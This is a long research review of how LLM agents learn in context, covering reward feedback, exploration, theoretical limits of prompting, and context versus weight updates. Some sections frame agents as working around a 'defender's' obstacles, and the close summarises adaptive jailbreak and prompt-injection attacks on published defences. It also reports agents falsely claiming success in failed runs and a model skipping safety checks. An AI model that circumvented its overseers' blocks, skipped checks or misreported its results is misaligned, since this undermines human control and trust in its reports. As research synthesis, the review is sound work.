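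Later that year, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues got models to learn by making the procedure more random (*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, 2024). In one task, a model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories and was told only whether each guess was right. Each prompt contained about a tenth of its earlier correct guesses, chosen at random. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the prompt contained every earlier guess, right and wrong, models did not learn effectively. Removing or inverting the rewards also eliminated nearly all the gains.

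Rewards therefore mattered to the system as a whole, but the harness used them to discard wrong guesses, so the model saw only correct examples and didn't need to interpret a reward. When Monea and colleagues left the wrong guesses in and kept the random selection, models still learned, though less, which suggests they made some use of the labels themselves.

### The case that rewards work

Song and colleagues had models attempt the same task repeatedly, with all earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and scored each step from 0 to 3, according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. Within 50 attempts it solved 90% of 100 problems. It solved 49% when picking the best of many independent attempts, 47% with Self-Refine and 44% with Reflexion. In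 the last two methods, the model criticizes its own work in words.

The lead was smaller in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100 with rewards in context, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts.

These comparisons rule out the simplest explanation, that the model succeeds only because it gets many tries. Song and colleagues also found that performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and when they withheld rewards and asked for a different answer each time. But neither test isolates the effect of the reward. A zero reward for a good attempt is false information that may steer the model away from it, and the second test also changed the instructions.

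The most interesting test used the abstracts of 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model saw only a paper's title and tried to write its abstract, and the reward was the share of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, while the model with rewards in context reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The model could not have memorized these abstracts, so the gain seems to come from the rewards. But longer abstracts tend to score higher, and none of the other methods showed the model its attempts with false rewards.

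A model can improve over repeated rounds without outside information. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's answers to practice questions when they agreed with the majority of its own answers. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. Performance declined in later rounds, which they attribute to the growing context.

### The case that rewards hardly matter

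In October, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* describes how they showed a model its earlier attempts with true, flipped, random or no rewards. Flipped rewards make the best attempt look like the worst. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, worked on 40 tasks from ScienceWorld and 40 from each of two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It had ten attempts at each ScienceWorld task and 50 at each programming problem, where the reward was the share of tests passed.

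The model improved under all four conditions and clearly beat a version with no memory of its attempts. By the last attempt, it scored 2.8 percentage points higher with true rewards than with random ones on MBPP+ and 0.5 points higher on HumanEval+, but 0.8 points lower on ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant. With flipped rewards, the model scored slightly lower on the programming problems than with true ones, but still well above the baseline.

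The margins of error are wide, though. On HumanEval+, the results are compatible with true rewards adding as much as 13 points over no rewards. In ScienceWorld, each attempt also includes the game's responses to the model's actions, so the model still has a record of what worked when the reward is removed.

In a second test, six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5 mini, each saw five fixed attempts per problem with true, random or flipped rewards. True rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and the version with no memory in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This count probably understates the effect of rewards, since a problem that a model solved equally often under every condition counts as unaffected.

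Kwon and colleagues then found that the model copied its earlier attempts. Without any memory, 16.3% of Qwen's programs happened to match one of ten sampled attempts. Showing the model those ten attempts without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. With true rewards it was 30.5%, and labelling every attempt a failure lowered it only to about 27%. An attempt's position mattered more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of outputs that copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

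The rewards pushed copying only slightly in the right direction. With true rewards, the model reproduced its best attempt in 3.0% of outputs and its worst in 2.5%. The gap was larger in a variant in the paper's appendix, where the model wrote a short thought before its program and the figures were 5.7% and 1.3%. The model may have been using the rewards better, or it may have recognized the better program by reading it. The format of the rewards also seems to matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards did harm performance.

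### Where the dispute stands

Both sides agree that models process the reward. Song and colleagues examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on. In 29% of them, attention to an attempt varied with the reward randomly assigned to it, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This shows that the model is sensitive to the reward, but not that it makes better choices as a result.

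Kwon and colleagues make a strong case that a small model answering without much reasoning improves mostly because it sees its own attempts. Their results do not establish this for larger models, since they tested none known to exceed 100 billion parameters and their main experiments gave the model little or no room to reason. Song and colleagues used stronger models but did not measure how well they perform with random rewards. Running GPT-4.1, or preferably a model from late 2026, on the unseen abstracts with random scores would do much to settle whether stronger models also improve mostly from seeing their own attempts.

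When adapting to a new obstacle, a model that mostly copies and varies its own attempts can find only solutions it was already fairly likely to produce. If the reward guides its attempts instead, it can reach solutions it would not otherwise have proposed, as long as some of those attempts move toward them.

### Why agents avoid the right option

In a bandit problem, a language model has expectations about the options based on their names, while a UCB rule does not. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how these expectations affect exploration, using three options that paid about 75, 50 and 25. In a farming version, the options had names like "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". The names were either helpful or misleading. When they were misleading, the desert gave the best harvest.

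The table shows regret in a version about recommending clothes, as a fraction of the regret from always choosing the worst option.

| Chooser | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The payoffs in these runs had no random variation, so trying each option once would have been enough to identify the best. Helpful names let the models skip this testing and beat UCB. With misleading names, skipping it kept them on an option that paid only a third as much as the best one. Gemini did well in most other versions, and each figure comes from only ten runs, but the pattern for the other two models is too strong to be an accident.

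Models also have trouble exploring when they try to. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in chemistry and biology. In one case, a reaction had 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients and conditions, and the model could test 50 of them in ten rounds. The result of each test came from published data.

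Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but they chose combinations closer to ones they had already tested than a greedy statistical method did. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual its next choices were. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models do act on the intention but are bad at picking informative experiments, a problem they call a competence gap.

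This resembles the copying that Kwon and colleagues found, and it suggests another way to interpret tests that scramble rewards. As Akke and colleagues note about an earlier study, scrambling the results leaves the same experiments in the context. If a model stays close to those experiments whatever their results, its performance may barely change under scrambling even though it responds to feedback.

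### What helped

Telling a model to explore has mixed effects. Austin and colleagues found that warning models about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try far more of the three options. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful. In the biochemical tasks, an instruction to explore had no effect. When Kwon and colleagues told Qwen to try a different direction, it copied old attempts as often as before. The results probably differ because it is obvious how to explore three named options, whereas exploring 1,728 combinations requires judging which ones are informative.

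A tool can supply that judgment. Akke and colleagues gave the models access to a statistical program that estimated each candidate's result and how uncertain the estimate was. One of its settings ranked candidates by

score = estimated result + 2 × uncertainty

which is the bonus rule from the two-option example in another form. With the tool, the models moved about halfway from their usual avoidance of uncertain candidates towards the behaviour of statistical methods that seek them out. When the researchers also removed the raw list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from it only through the tool, they explored about as much as a standard exploration method. Better exploration did not reliably produce better results, however. The tool brought no consistent gain in performance, and removing the history helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

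Two other studies also suggest that agents stick less to what they have already tried when a summary replaces the raw history. In a longer test by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 neglected the best button throughout the second half of about five runs in 40 when it saw the raw history, and about one in 40 when it saw averages, though that difference is too small to mean much alone. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Qwen's old programs with a written reflection on what had gone wrong, matches with those programs fell to about 12%, lower than with no memory at all. Raw records did well on Continual Learning Bench and *Learn2Play Bench*, but they also seem to keep agents close to their earlier attempts, so the better choice depends on whether the solution is close to those attempts.

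Agents can also explore before they have a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three simulated environments for up to 100 steps and counted how many of the important places, objects and possible actions the models found. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using each model's notes.

| Explorer | Share discovered | Effect of its notes on task success |
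|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |

Opus 4.5 can evidently explore thoroughly when exploration is its only task. Weak exploration led to worse results than no exploration, probably because incomplete notes distracted the model that used them.

Training on tasks alone made Qwen3-4B explore less well, lowering the share it discovered to 18.8%. When Ye and colleagues also rewarded exploration in some of the training runs, the model succeeded on 79.5% of tasks after exploring first, compared with 73.5% after task-only training. This training changes the weights, but the model can then explore new surroundings without further updates.

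### Solutions that look bad

An obstacle is hard for these agents when the only way past it is an option that looks bad. The option may have an unpromising name, have failed the first time, or be very different from anything the agent has tried. In GemForge, Opus 5 avoided a whole class of combinations after a single failure. A capable agent can try every option when tests take few resources and failures are visible. The obstacle becomes serious when each attempt takes many resources, when there are too many options to try, or when a mediocre option works well enough that the agent stops looking.

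Running many copies of a model helps with some of these obstacles. The unlucky start in the two-option example traps 16% of greedy learners, so if ten learn separately, the chance that it traps them all is about one in 90 million. One learner that finds the better option can then tell the rest. But copies of a model also share biases from training. When the clothing options had misleading ranks as names, such as "Highest" for the worst, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning that it chose the worst option practically every time in all ten runs. A hundred more copies with the same prompt would most likely have done the same. They needed an instruction, a tool or a source of randomness that made at least one of them try an option they were all biased against.

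## What a prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

The copies of OLMo that kept choosing the worst clothes might have chosen well with a different instruction and the same weights. Perhaps an agent can fix any failure of a frozen model by finding the right prompt. Theorists have tried to work out whether such a prompt always exists. Some results point to firm limits, while others seem to show there are none.

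### Attention with and without a prefix

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. Tokens influence one another in the attention layers. At each position, an attention layer gives a positive score to every token available to that position. It divides the scores by their total to get shares that add up to 1, then multiplies each token's value by its share and outputs the sum. The layer computes the scores and values from the tokens' vectors, using the model's weights.

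Suppose the layer gives three tokens, A, B and C, scores of 6, 3 and 1. Their values are 10, 20 and 40. (Real values are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same.) The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 16

Now a prefix adds a fourth token in front of the other three, with a score of 10 and a value of 50. This raises the total score from 10 to 20.

| Token | Score | Value | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
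|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 10 | 50 | – | 0.50 |
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The output rises to 33, which is half the prefix's value plus half the old output (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 16). In general, if the prefix takes a share a and has a value v,

new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that a prefix can't change how much attention a layer gives A, B and C relative to each other. The score for A depends only on A, the position doing the reading and the weights, so the prefix can't affect it. Whatever the prefix contains, A still gets twice the share of B and six times the share of C. A longer prefix mixes in more values but doesn't change those ratios. If a task requires the layer to attend mostly to C, the weights have to change.

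The result also covers prefixes made of vectors that need not match any word. Researchers can tune these vectors directly and insert new ones at every layer. These methods can do everything an ordinary prompt can and more, so any limit on them also applies to ordinary prompts.

### Calling up skills and combining them

Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it succeeded 91% of the time. When they trained its weights further, it learned to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy but could no longer sort in ascending order. When they instead froze the weights and tuned a prefix, it never sorted a list in descending order. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

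A second model had learned four tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Without a prefix, it chose among them roughly at random. With a tuned prefix, it performed the desired task 90% to 98% of the time. The prefix again left the ratios among the original tokens unchanged, but the value it added was enough to select one of the skills the model already had.

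Prefixes could also combine skills. A prefix taught a deeper model with the same four skills to sort the digits and then add one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix couldn't teach it to replace each digit with the number of times that digit appeared (1% accuracy). A shortage of adjustable numbers wasn't the cause, because in a related test a small addition to the weights reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with equally many adjustable numbers scored 0%.

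These are toy models. A large language model has learned far more skills, so a much larger range of new tasks will be combinations of things it can already do.

### Where the limit stops applying

The fixed ratios hold only within one layer. The second layer takes the output of the first as its input, and the prefix has already changed that output, so the second layer's attention scores can change too. Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix can make the second layer attend more to certain tokens, but gives less control than training does over how a score depends jointly on the two tokens in a pair. After dozens of layers, with other processing in between, the arithmetic no longer gives a simple rule for what a prompt can do.

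The derivation also assumes that the added text comes before the material it is meant to affect. An agent usually writes its reasoning after reading about an obstacle, so the new text can depend on what it has read. A task that the model cannot do in one pass may therefore be easy for the agent as a whole. For example, a model that sorts only in ascending order could produce a descending list by writing out the ascending list and then copying it backwards, if it had learned to copy backwards. An agent in a terminal could run a sorting command.

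### Prefixes that can approximate any function

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), published four months later by the same group, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a single attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if it has the right prefix.

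The prefix works like a table of examples. Each vector holds one possible input and its correct output. For a new input, the head gives the largest shares of attention to the nearest examples and averages their outputs. With enough examples, the average comes as close as desired to the correct output. The ratios among the original tokens' shares are still fixed, but they no longer matter because the prefix contains all the information about the task.

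The construction needs T + 2 attention layers to approximate any continuous function of a whole sequence of T tokens. In both cases the researchers chose the weights by hand, and they consider the weights for sequences very unlikely to arise from training on real data. They proved that at least one model can be adapted to any such function with prefixes, not that every model can. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that there is a transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt for each task.

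The prefixes can also be extraordinarily long. For a permitted error of ε on a sphere with m dimensions, the 2024 proof guarantees success with a length that grows in proportion to

(1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

With eight dimensions, the exponent is 378, so halving the permitted error multiplies the prefix length that guarantees it by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. Shorter prefixes might work, since the formula only gives a length that is sufficient.

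More recent work removes the need for special weights and shortens the prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) showed that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights is almost certainly enough. In eight dimensions, for reasonably smooth functions, halving the typical error takes about a thousand times as many prefix vectors, ignoring slower-growing factors. That factor is still large, but far smaller than 2³⁷⁸.

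The proofs show that a frozen model can store a solution in its context, but not how an agent would find one. Hsu and Lai calculate the prefix from the model's exact weights and a set of correct answers, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to words. An agent facing a new obstacle writes in words and doesn't yet have the answers.

### New meanings that models encode but do not use

In February 2026, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues examined a more practical weakness of language models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They placed common words such as "city" and "wing" at random on a hidden grid or line. They then gave the model either a long walk through the grid, in which each step moved to a neighbouring word, or pairs of neighbouring words from the line. In this setting, a word's only useful meaning is its place on the grid or line.

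The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion), all open models. As the models read more, their internal vectors for words that were neighbours on the hidden map generally moved closer together, until the arrangement of the vectors resembled the map. The researchers wanted to know whether the models could use this information.

In one test, models had to name a word that could come next in a walk. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The vectors were about equally good in both cases, so in the second case the models failed to use information that the vectors contained.

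A harder test added examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two rows below it, then asked for the match to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models got about 40% right. For one-step rules, picking at random from the words seen next to the given one would score 33%, so 40% is barely better than guessing. The same score is more impressive for two-step rules, where a neighbouring word is never correct. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models passed 75%. This suggests those models could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a map they had inferred themselves.

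The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could reason at length before answering, and some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when they were given the coordinates. Telling the frontier models the size of the grid and that the rule concerned positions also helped, but didn't make them fully reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when the researchers restricted its reasoning, while Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning.

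Lepori and colleagues call the unused information "inert", but the models may instead never have had a usable map. Vectors for neighbouring words might move together only because the model is recalling which words appeared side by side, which would not help it find a word two rows away.

A September follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), suggests that a few worked examples can make models use the information they have encoded. It adapts the grid task and alters a model's internal vectors. If the model's predictions change, it must have been using those vectors. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding completed examples without success, so the details of the examples probably matter.

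The failure resembles Opus 4.7's in cd82, where it recorded what two keys did but never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best models have since become much more capable than the 2025 models in the grid study. Tools would also help, since a short program can reconstruct the grid from the pairs of neighbouring words.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

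Someone who says a frozen model cannot do a task may mean that no prompt would work, that a prompt would work but the agent cannot find it, or that the agent can find one but it takes up too much context. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for a defender.

The hardest claim to establish is that no prompt would work, because the next prompt might succeed even after a thousand have failed. Counting can sometimes prove it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000²⁰ answers of twenty, so for any given question, ten-token prompts cannot produce most of the twenty-token answers. This matters little in practice, since nearly all of those answers are gibberish. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger limit on prompts made of ordinary tokens. For some sets of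 questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers, even if prompt length grows as a fixed power of answer length.

The test that Petrov and colleagues used on the counting task gives better evidence about a particular model. If a tuned prefix fails and a small change to the weights succeeds, the model probably lacks a skill that prompts can't supply. The agent then needs new weights, or a tool that does the work for it.

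A suitable prompt can also exist without the agent being able to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The theorem concerns the worst case, and people find useful prompts every day. Still, agents miss some of them. GPT-5.5, for example, did far better with Ye's scheduling tools once it had an instruction on when to switch. An obstacle that the right instruction can overcome gives a defender little lasting protection, because once any person or agent finds that instruction, every copy of the agent can receive it in a text file.

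The remaining difficulty is how long the prompt must be. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from training and updates them as it reads. Suppose training has left the odds against a new rule at a million to one. If each observation is twice as likely under the new rule as under the old one, 20 observations bring the odds to about even. If each is only 1% more likely, it takes about 1,390. If training has ruled out the new rule completely, no number of observations will help.

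A harness can reduce the amount of text the model has to process at each step by storing notes outside the context and loading only the relevant ones. This works well for a list of renamed files, where each step needs one entry, but less well for something like a new programming language, where each step may depend on much of the material at once. Extending the prompt indefinitely would not solve this either. Yu and colleagues proved that when a prompt is long enough relative to the answer, the model gives the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. They did not show that the prompts people use today are long enough for this to happen.

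The simplest way to separate these explanations is to give the agent the best help that fits in its context. In the terminal tasks, the short note about the hidden change recovered most of the lost performance, so the agents had lost that share because they lacked the information in the note. The rest is harder to interpret, because a more detailed note might have recovered some of it too.

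## The same agent with and without weight updates

Researchers can look for the limits of context by having the same agent learn from the same tasks in two ways, once by keeping its experience in context and once by updating its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Keeping experience in context brought much larger gains on average, but it added little on a set of database tasks, and agents that relied on it often stopped checking their answers.

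### Fourteen ways to learn from the same tasks

The 109 tasks come from four environments: 22 bug reports for the Python library xarray, 21 jobs in simulated apps, 22 measurements in ScienceWorld's laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to repair on one financial database. Tasks in the same environment share details such as code layout or table names, so lessons from early tasks can help with later ones. Each learning method went through every environment five times, with the tasks in a different order each time.

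The agent makes 16 separate attempts at each task, and its score is the share that succeed. It learns from these attempts only after all 16 are finished, so the score reflects what it learned from earlier tasks. It then makes at least 16 more attempts, which add experience but do not count toward the score.

On the context route, the harness puts records of earlier attempts in front of the new task, up to about 76,000 tokens. Four policies differ in whether they keep failed attempts and whether they drop the oldest records or stop adding new ones when the space is full.

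Two methods update the weights. The first, GRPO, here compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16. If four attempts earn 1 and twelve earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the failed ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25. The second, self-distillation, trains the model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has also read a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The four context policies, the two training methods and their eight combinations make fourteen in total.

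| Way of learning | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| The same policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The best policy kept only records of successes and stopped adding them when the space was full. Adding GRPO raised the average under all four policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, but this agent made most of its gains with fixed weights. With the best policy, GRPO added 2.2 points, not much more than the margin of error, and success in the apps fell.

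### Where context added little

On the database tasks, the four context policies scored between 27.9% and 32.7%, compared with 28.5% for no learning. GRPO alone, which trains the weights, scored 33.1%, about the same as the best context policy.

This may be because each faulty query contains its own mistake, so knowing the tables helps an agent but is not enough to fix the query. A shortage of space for records of earlier tasks does not explain it. Under one policy, the agent still had records of about 19 earlier database tasks when it reached the last one, and its average success was exactly the same as without them. With the same policy on xarray tasks, it had room for only about six earlier tasks, yet its success nearly tripled, from 13.4% to 39.4%.

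The tie is also partly due to the number of tasks. GRPO made eight updates per task, for a total of 352 on the database and about 170 in each of the other environments.

The agent failed some database tasks both with and without weight updates. One task required a count of loans by card type, and the grader rejected answers whose rows were not in an order that the instructions never mentioned. The agent failed all 16 attempts with no learning, with context, with GRPO and with self-distillation. GRPO does not help when every attempt earns the same reward, because no attempt is better than average and so there is none to reinforce. To get past such an obstacle, an agent needs information or a skill that its own attempts have not supplied.

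### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Experience in context made the agent's attempts shorter. In the apps, it almost stopped looking up how commands work, and in the laboratory it looked around the rooms less often. Nothing about the commands or rooms had changed, so checking less did no harm.

On the database, however, the agent increasingly submitted a repair without running a query first. In the loan task, the agent with context ran no queries in any of its 16 attempts, while the agents with no learning and with GRPO queried the database in every attempt. A query shows the current data and whether a proposed answer works, which records of other tasks cannot show.

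Adding GRPO restored some of the checking, while lookups stayed low. On the database, the share of attempts that included a query fell at first, then recovered towards the level of the agent with no learning. One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the agent with context alone requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without reading back its requests. It may have copied that figure, a quarter of $125, from an earlier version of the task. The agent that also had GRPO requested $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for the agent with context alone.

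GRPO may have this effect because a reward on the current task favours attempts that caught a mistake, while a record of a past success leads the agent to repeat the same steps. But the study does not establish that the extra checks caused the higher scores. In another database task, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and got two right. With context and self-distillation, it ran no queries and got six right.

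### After a silent change

The environments in this study never changed, so the agent could often skip a check and still succeed. When a defender changes the environment, the old records become wrong, and an agent that doesn't check will keep following them.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and small calendar, task-list and mail services. After an agent completed a task, the service changed one detail without notice. In one case, the calendar renamed the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests with the old name, but stored the event with no participants.

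In some tests the documentation was incomplete. For example, it gave the priority range as 1 to 4 but not which end was highest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. When the tool's description listed the new fields or values, agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 49% of the time, while those with no experience nearly always succeeded. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

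Whether an agent recovered depended almost entirely on whether it checked the result. Among runs with complete documentation that began with the outdated form, 94 of the 97 that read back the stored result succeeded, and 183 of the 184 that didn't read it back failed. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every result and nearly always recovered.

An instruction can also restore the habit of checking, without new weights. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back the result and correct any mismatch, success rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. These runs took more than twice as many model calls as a run with valid experience. A notice that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%, but unlike the note in the terminal tasks, it did not describe the change.

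Stronger models than these six can also lose the habit. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the cause was a user's request that Claude Sonnet 4.6 prioritize speed on minor coding chores, rather than a run of successes. In later high-stakes coding scenarios, the model skipped a safety check it could have run itself 72% of the time when it had its notes from those chores, compared with under 1% without memory.

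A silent change can therefore work better against experienced agents than against new ones. The advantage lasts only until an agent checks its results.

### Two results that favour weights

In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026), an agent did far better with weight updates than without them. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to obey several rules in its system prompt, such as never revealing a codeword, while a second model tried to make it break one. The attacker could send up to three messages per scenario and learned after each whether it had worked. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program judged its replies.

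One version of the agent kept up to 20,000 tokens of feedback on earlier attacks in its system prompt, dropping the oldest feedback first. Other versions used the same kind of feedback to train a small set of added weights. At the end, the agent with no learning resisted 27.2% of attacks, and the one with feedback in its prompt resisted 24.1%. Agents trained with three different methods resisted 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%.

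Fallah and colleagues explain that the attacker needs to break only one rule, while the defender must obey all of them, in combinations that earlier examples may not cover. The general priority of following the system prompt, whatever the user writes, carries over between scenarios, and training seems to have taught it better than a list of old attacks did. The context version may also have been weak, because its prompt was full of the attackers' own words and the published search for good settings covers only the training methods. A short general rule might have worked better than the raw records.

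Self-distillation was the best method here, but it lowered the average in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues. So the value of a weight update depends heavily on the training method and the feedback, and neither study shows which approach is better in general.

The attacker in this experiment had fixed weights and adapted only in context. The defence rate for an agent with no learning was 54.3% against one message and 27.2% against three. Three independent tries at equally hard scenarios would have cut the rate even further, to about 16% (0.543³), so the extra tries could explain the drop without any learning. An agent looking for a way around a block is in the same position as the attacker, because it needs only one success.

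*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, September 2026) compared adaptation with and without weight updates in agents working with people. Thirty participants each completed 20 tasks with an agent, writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. Ten participants worked with agents that stored lessons as notes, and ten with agents whose weights were trained to prefer the corrected version of their work to the first draft. The other ten worked with agents that did not adapt. The model was Qwen3.6-35B. The table shows the share of each person's criteria that the agent met on its own.

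| Route and task | Before | After | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, abstracts | 81.7% | 85.4% | 20% |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8% | 86.5% | 22% |
| Context, charts | 77.0% | 86.9% | 43% |
| Weights, charts | 69.0% | 81.1% | 39% |

Training the weights and giving the agent notes worked about equally well on these tasks. On 30 new tasks of each kind, training added 5.0 points for both abstracts and charts, while notes added 3.3 for abstracts and 2.2 for charts. Different people used each method and set their own criteria, so small differences mean little. The notes also had the advantage of being written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

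### What each route costs

The clearest advantage of training the weights in this study was lower token use. Agents with trained weights read 62.6% fewer input tokens than agents with notes when writing abstracts, and 88.3% fewer when making charts. They also wrote slightly less than agents that did not adapt, while agents with notes wrote 20.1% more than those agents for abstracts and 6.1% more for charts.

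These savings leave out the time and hardware used for training. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60 seconds. Training ran alongside the scenarios, so it added little delay, but it took up a second high-end processor. A note needs no training and can help on the next task. Training makes more sense for a lesson that the agent will use many times.

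Training can also make later learning harder. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then on checking facts. Its accuracy at checking facts fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. When they alternated weight updates with prompt revisions during the mathematics training, the model learned to check facts about as well as one without that training.

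If an agent has learned through both context and weight updates, a copy needs both its records and its trained weights to perform as well. Mirtaheri and colleagues retested one agent on the xarray tasks it had learned with context and GRPO. It succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with its trained weights and its records, 32.1% with the weights alone and 23.6% with the records alone.

### What a small model and related tasks leave open

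Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and it ran without extended reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of its records or notice more often that they no longer apply. The researchers also chose tasks with shared structure, which makes any kind of experience more useful, but a defender's change may remove the structure the agent learned.

How well harness changes compare with weight changes also depends on the subject. In *WHALE* (2026), changing only the harness worked about as well as changing only the weights for search questions, but much worse for mathematics and chess puzzles. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used another small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that revising the prompt was the quickest way to learn changed facts from Wikipedia, but it reduced accuracy on facts that had stayed the same.

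The main comparisons also don't show how much an agent can gain from weight updates. Mirtaheri et al., Fallah et al. and Wang et al. trained only small sets of added weights, on between 20 and 100 tasks at a time. Developers train new models on far more tasks, and that training probably accounts for most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3.

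## Adaptive attacks on language model defences

The attacker in the experiment by Fallah and colleagues had three messages to make an agent break a rule. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers far more queries, up to 800 per task in one case. They attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

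The defences address jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for example to get it to explain how to build a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in something an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. In both cases the attacker has to get around a defence, just as a blocked agent has to get around an obstacle.

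### What changes between attempts

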